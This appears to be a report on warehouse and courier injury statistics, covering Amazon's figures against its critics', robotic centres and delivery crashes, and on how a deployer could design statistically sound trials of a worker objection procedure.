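Some of the evidence about pace comes from the busiest weeks of the year, such as Prime Day and Black Friday. The researchers found that sprains and strains rose more in those weeks at robotic centres than at traditional ones, and that this difference was larger than the one for cuts, fractures and bruises. This pattern would be expected if a faster pace causes strain. With invented numbers, suppose sprains rise by 30 at robotic centres and 10 at traditional ones, while cuts rise by 8 and 6. The extra rise at robotic centres is 20 for sprains and 2 for cuts, which leaves 18 sprains that a general increase in accidents wouldn't explain.

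Whether the robots made the warehouses safer depends on the mix of injuries beforehand. If a traditional centre had 50 severe and 50 non-severe injuries, the estimates imply 30 severe and about 89 non-severe with robots, a rise in the total of about 19 per cent. If it had 70 severe and 30 non-severe, they imply 42 severe and about 53 non-severe, a fall of about 5 per cent. The total rises whenever non-severe injuries make up more than about a third of injuries at the start. A company that counted only lost-time injuries would report a 40 per cent improvement in both cases.

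Amazon says that its recordable and lost-time rates were both lower at robotic sites in 2022, by 15 and 18 per cent respectively according to Retail Brew's *Amazon says new robots will improve safety. Critics aren't so sure* (2023). The comparison covers only one year, and sites with robots may handle lighter goods. The fulfilment-centre study covers more years, but Amazon didn't choose at random where to put its robots, so other differences between the centres may also explain part of the study's results.

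The study is about robots and the pace of work. It has no data on whether workers questioned instructions or what happened when they did, so it can't show whether a better objection procedure would prevent injuries. It does show that a deployer should decide which injuries to count before a trial begins, because a deployer that chose afterwards could pick the measure that made its results look best.

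### Amazon's figures and its critics' figures

American warehouse employers recorded 72,800 injuries and illnesses in 2025, 5.5 per cent fewer than the year before. The rate for injuries alone fell from 4.6 to 4.4 per 100 full-time workers.

Amazon reports a larger improvement. In its American warehouses, the recordable rate fell by 16 per cent in 2025, while the lost-time rate didn't change. Compared with six years earlier, the recordable rate was 39 per cent lower and the lost-time rate 79 per cent lower. The Star's *Amazon claims warehouses are getting safer. Critics say progress is too slow* (2025) gives Amazon's figure for 2019 as 8.7 incidents per 100 workers. If that is the starting point, the 2025 rate was about 5.3, above the industry's 4.5.

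Amazon's critics start from 2020, when the rate was much lower and the company suspended discipline for slow work for part of the year. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, has an interest in making Amazon look bad, but its report *Failure to Deliver* (2025) uses the records that Amazon sent to OSHA. This table gives rates per 100 full-time workers, calculated from the report's counts for Amazon's American warehouses and delivery sites.

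| Type of case | 2020 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost time | 2.6 | 1.2 | −55% |
| Light duty | 3.3 | 4.5 | +35% |
| Other recordable | 0.6 | 0.4 | −43% |
| All recordable | 6.6 | 6.0 | −9% |

Lost-time injuries at Amazon more than halved while the total hardly changed, so the company and its critics can each cite a correct figure. Injuries may have become milder, or managers may have become better at finding light work for injured people. Light work can be good for a worker who wants to keep earning, but it changes the category in which her injury is counted without making it less painful.

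Whether light-duty cases count as serious also affects comparisons with other companies. The Strategic Organizing Center counts both lost-time and light-duty cases as "serious" injuries, and finds 5.9 per 100 workers at Amazon's warehouses in 2024, against 3.0 at other warehouses. The study of robots would count a light-duty case as non-severe. Amazon's rate for lost-time cases alone was about 1.0 per 100 workers, lower than the rate at other warehouses.

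The choice of benchmark also affects how safe a company appears. Amazon's warehouses had a recordable rate of 6.2 in 2024. Amazon compared this with the average for warehouses with at least 1,000 employees, which was 5.4 in the figures then available, and defended that method when the Senate committee objected, according to Michigan Public (2024). Amazon's rate was 15 per cent above that average, but 29 per cent above the average of 4.8 for warehouses of every size. Both averages include Amazon, and excluding it raises the gap to 66 per cent.

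Amazon is so big that its own injury rate largely determines the benchmark it prefers. The Nation (2024) reports that Amazon had 79 per cent of the jobs in large warehouses and 86 per cent of the injuries. Other companies therefore had 21 per cent of the jobs and 14 per cent of the injuries, which makes Amazon's injury rate about 1.6 times theirs. Building size can't explain much of the difference, because all of these warehouses are large.

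### Crashes among couriers

Employers of couriers and messengers recorded 75,200 injuries and illnesses in 2025, an increase of 11.4 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Light-duty cases rose by 9,500 and the total by 7,700, so other cases must have fallen. These figures cover every kind of injury, including dog bites and back injuries, and omit the self-employed. They can't show whether an app's deadlines or routes cause crashes.

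A platform has better data for that, because it knows when each courier was working and which instructions she had. Accidents fell by 60 per cent among Baedal Minjok riders who adopted AI dispatch, which suggests that changing how an app gives out orders can make riders much safer, although cautious riders may have been more willing to adopt it.

The platform also has to decide what to divide the number of crashes by. In a hypothetical example, a new dispatch rule leads couriers to make more deliveries per hour.

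| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 1 million | 1 million |
| Deliveries | 2 million | 3 million |
| Crashes | 20 | 24 |
| Crashes per million hours | 20 | 24 |
| Crashes per million deliveries | 10 | 8 |

The new rule looks 20 per cent safer per delivery, but a courier who works the same hours is 20 per cent more likely to crash. The platform should publish both figures and use the hourly one to judge couriers' safety.

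A platform could test whether deadlines cause crashes by adding a few minutes to the time allowed on randomly chosen days, without cutting anyone's pay. It should count crashes from insurance claims as well as couriers' own reports, because a courier who fears losing her account may not report a minor collision. Crashes are rare, so the platform would also need to track a more frequent sign of danger, such as hard braking or speeding. A courier who brakes hard to avoid a child has done the right thing, so the platform should compare totals under the usual and extended deadlines and not use the data to score individual couriers.

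### How many workers an injury trial needs

Suppose a deployer gives a new objection procedure to half its workers and compares their injuries with everyone else's. These figures are illustrative. The usual rate is 6 injuries per 100 worker-years, and the procedure would reduce it by 20 per cent to 4.8. The number of worker-years needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂) / (*λ*₁ − *λ*₂)²

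Here *λ*₁ is the usual rate per worker, 0.06, and *λ*₂ is the reduced rate, 0.048. The 1.96 gives the trial at most a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference when none exists. The 0.84 gives it a power of 80 per cent, which is the chance of detecting the reduction if it is real. The trial needs about 5,900 worker-years in each group, during which the deployer would expect about 354 injuries without the procedure and 283 with it.

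A warehouse with 300 full-time workers, split into two equal groups, would need 39 years to compare the groups' injury rates reliably. The warehouse would typically have about 18 injuries a year, but chance alone could easily put the count anywhere from 10 to 26, so a fall of three or four after the procedure began would be no evidence that it worked.

The number of warehouses the trial needs depends on how much their underlying injury rates vary. If the rates were all the same, a trial with 40 such warehouses, half of them using the procedure, would take about a year. But warehouses differ in their layout, goods and managers. If these differences give the rates a standard deviation of a quarter of the average, a one-year trial would need about 82 warehouses, because 200 injuries at one badly run site are weaker evidence about the procedure than 200 spread over many sites.

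The trial would need to be even larger if it counted only severe injuries. At the industry's lost-time rate of 1.4, detecting a 20 per cent fall would take about 25,000 worker-years in each group. American warehouses had 32 deaths in 2024, and the industry now employs about 1.8 million people. Detecting a 20 per cent fall in the death rate would take roughly 20 million worker-years in each group.

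A 20 per cent reduction may also be optimistic. More than half of Amazon's recordable injuries are strains and sprains from repetitive movement, awkward postures or heavy lifting. A picker who objects might avoid lifting one heavy case, but she would still make the other 2,000 picks in her shift at the same pace. If only one injury in five came from an instruction that a worker had reason to question, and the procedure prevented half of those, injuries would fall by 10 per cent. Detecting that would take about 25,000 worker-years in each group, even if the study counted every recordable injury.

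A trial that finds no significant fall in injuries would therefore usually be inconclusive. A deployer shouldn't abandon the procedure because of such a result, or wait for a significant one before repairing a rack that workers have reported.

### Faster measures

A study can detect a change in safety sooner by counting events that happen more often than injuries. If near misses, such as a forklift braking a metre from a picker, were ten times as common as injuries, detecting a 20 per cent change would take about 590 worker-years in each group instead of 5,900. But counts of these events are usually easier to manipulate than injury records.

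| Measure | How someone could game it | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Managers discourage reports, or workers file trivial ones to meet a quota | Compare reports with forklift and camera records |
| Hazards confirmed after a safety stop | A supervisor in a hurry marks a hazard as "none found" | Send a second person to recheck a random sample |
| Physical strain | Workers hide pain for fear of losing shifts, or managers send sore people home before a survey | Have an outside body run an anonymous survey |
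| Skipped breaks | A manager enters a break in the log while the worker keeps working | Look for scans and movements during recorded breaks |

A rise in reported near misses can be good news, since people who used to keep quiet may now be speaking up. Forklift sensors can record every sudden stop, whether or not anybody reports it. If reports double while sudden stops stay the same, reporting has probably improved and the danger hasn't changed. Drivers who know that sudden stops count against them may brake too late, so the deployer shouldn't use this measure to rank them.

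Confirmed hazards are hard to interpret for a similar reason. If workers start reporting twice as many damaged racks, the racks may be getting worse or the workers may be more willing to report damage. Unannounced inspections can help separate these explanations. An inspector walks through randomly chosen aisles where people have been working for at least an hour and counts the hazards that nobody has reported. If the procedure is working, that number should fall. The inspector must deal with every hazard she finds, so the count doesn't leave any worker less protected.

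Activity alone is a poor measure of safety. Amazon made 10.4 million safety inspections in 2025, and more than 200,000 of its employees used Dragonfly, its tool for safety suggestions. Neither number measures how many hazards anyone removed. Dragonfly now lets workers rate their manager's response, and these ratings are more useful to a deployer, provided the manager can't work out who gave a low one.

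Physical strain is worth measuring because it can build up for months before it becomes a recordable injury. The software already has each item's weight and shelf height, so it can calculate how much a picker lifts and how often she bends in a shift. A deployer could combine that with a weekly question about pain in the back, shoulders and wrists. If the total weight falls but the pain doesn't, the problem may be repetition. The deployer should collect the answers without names, and take legal advice before using sensors that could reveal someone's health.

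Breaks should be measured by how long workers actually rest, because software can record a full break when a worker didn't get one. A worker who logs out for 30 minutes but spends ten of them walking to the break room has rested for only 20. A useful measure is the share of shifts in which a worker got every break in full, away from her station. For couriers, the app can record time without an active order, but time spent waiting outside a restaurant for the next job shouldn't count as rest.

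No manager's bonus should depend on any of these numbers, because the easiest way to improve most of them is to record less. It also helps to use several measures that would be hard to manipulate at the same time. A manager can discourage near-miss reports fairly easily, but that won't change the forklift records and will probably increase the number of unreported hazards that inspectors find.

### Introducing the procedure site by site

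The simplest study, comparing injuries before and after a change, can easily mislead. Amazon's facilities had 770 serious injuries in one week of July 2024 and 1,032 the following week, when Prime Day took place. A procedure launched at the start of Prime Day week would have appeared to increase injuries by a third, while one launched straight after the holiday rush would probably have appeared to reduce them. Longer trends can mislead in the same way, since the recordable incident rate in Amazon's American warehouses fell by 16 per cent in 2025 alone.

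A deployer can avoid much of this by starting at different sites on different dates, in random order. For example, it could split 40 warehouses into four groups of ten and start each group on a different date.

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Old | New | New | New | New |
| Group B | Old | Old | New | New | New |
| Group C | Old | Old | Old | New | New |
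| Group D | Old | Old | Old | Old | New |

In the second quarter, the deployer can compare ten warehouses using the new procedure with 30 using the old one in the same season. It can also compare each warehouse with its own past. If injuries fall in group A in the second quarter, group B in the third and group C in the fourth, coincidence becomes a less likely explanation. Amazon's 2020 pause in discipline can't be checked this way, because it began everywhere at once, during a pandemic.

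The random order matters because managers will want to start where injuries are worst. Some of those sites will have had an unlucky year and would have improved anyway. Of 1,026 Amazon facilities with records for both 2023 and 2024, injury rates rose at 396, even though the company's overall rate fell. If a site is too dangerous to wait its turn, the deployer should start there immediately and leave it out of the comparison.

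With 300 workers at each site, this plan would produce 15,000 worker-years over 15 months, half of them under the new procedure. That looks like more than enough to detect a 20 per cent fall. But every site uses the old procedure in the first quarter and the new one in the last, so sites can't be compared directly in those quarters, and differences among warehouses would again increase the number of worker-years needed. Companies with fewer sites could pool their results if they agreed on the same procedure and the same definition of an injury.

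The old procedure also has to be acceptable, so every site needs a working safety stop and protection from retaliation from the first day. The deployer can stagger improvements beyond that minimum, such as automatically pausing the pace timer whenever a worker objects or telling workers what happened to their reports.

### Switching the procedure by shift

Smaller deployers can switch an improvement on and off within one building, choosing the shifts at random, so that they compare the same people, racks and products with and without it. This works well for events that happen many times a day. In the earlier illustration, workers made about 115 valid reports of danger in each shift. If automatically pausing the timer raised that to 138, and chance were the only source of variation, about four shifts with the pause and four without would be enough to detect the increase. Even if ordinary differences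 between shifts made the trial ten times as long, a building with three shifts a day could finish it within a month.

A change in near misses would take much longer to detect. At a rate of 60 near misses per 100 worker-years, with 300 people on each shift, detecting a 20 per cent change would take nearly a thousand shifts, or about eleven months. Injuries are unsuitable because there are too few of them, and because a bad back may come from weeks of lifting, so the deployer can't attribute it to the shift on which the picker reported the pain.

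Switching procedures between shifts also makes an improvement look weaker than it is. When a worker reports a damaged rack on Monday and someone repairs it, Tuesday's shift is safer whichever procedure it uses. A picker who learns on Monday that objecting doesn't count against her may also object on Tuesday, when the timer is running again, and fall behind. The deployer should therefore tell her at the start of each shift which rule applies. But a rule that keeps changing may not convince her that objecting is safe, so results from shifts with the pause may understate the effect of a permanent pause.

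Longer blocks, such as two weeks on and two weeks off, reduce these problems but leave fewer blocks to compare. Switching is better suited to small questions that don't depend on trust, such as whether pickers report more hazards with one button or a short menu. The deployer can then introduce the better version site by site and track injuries for as long as necessary.
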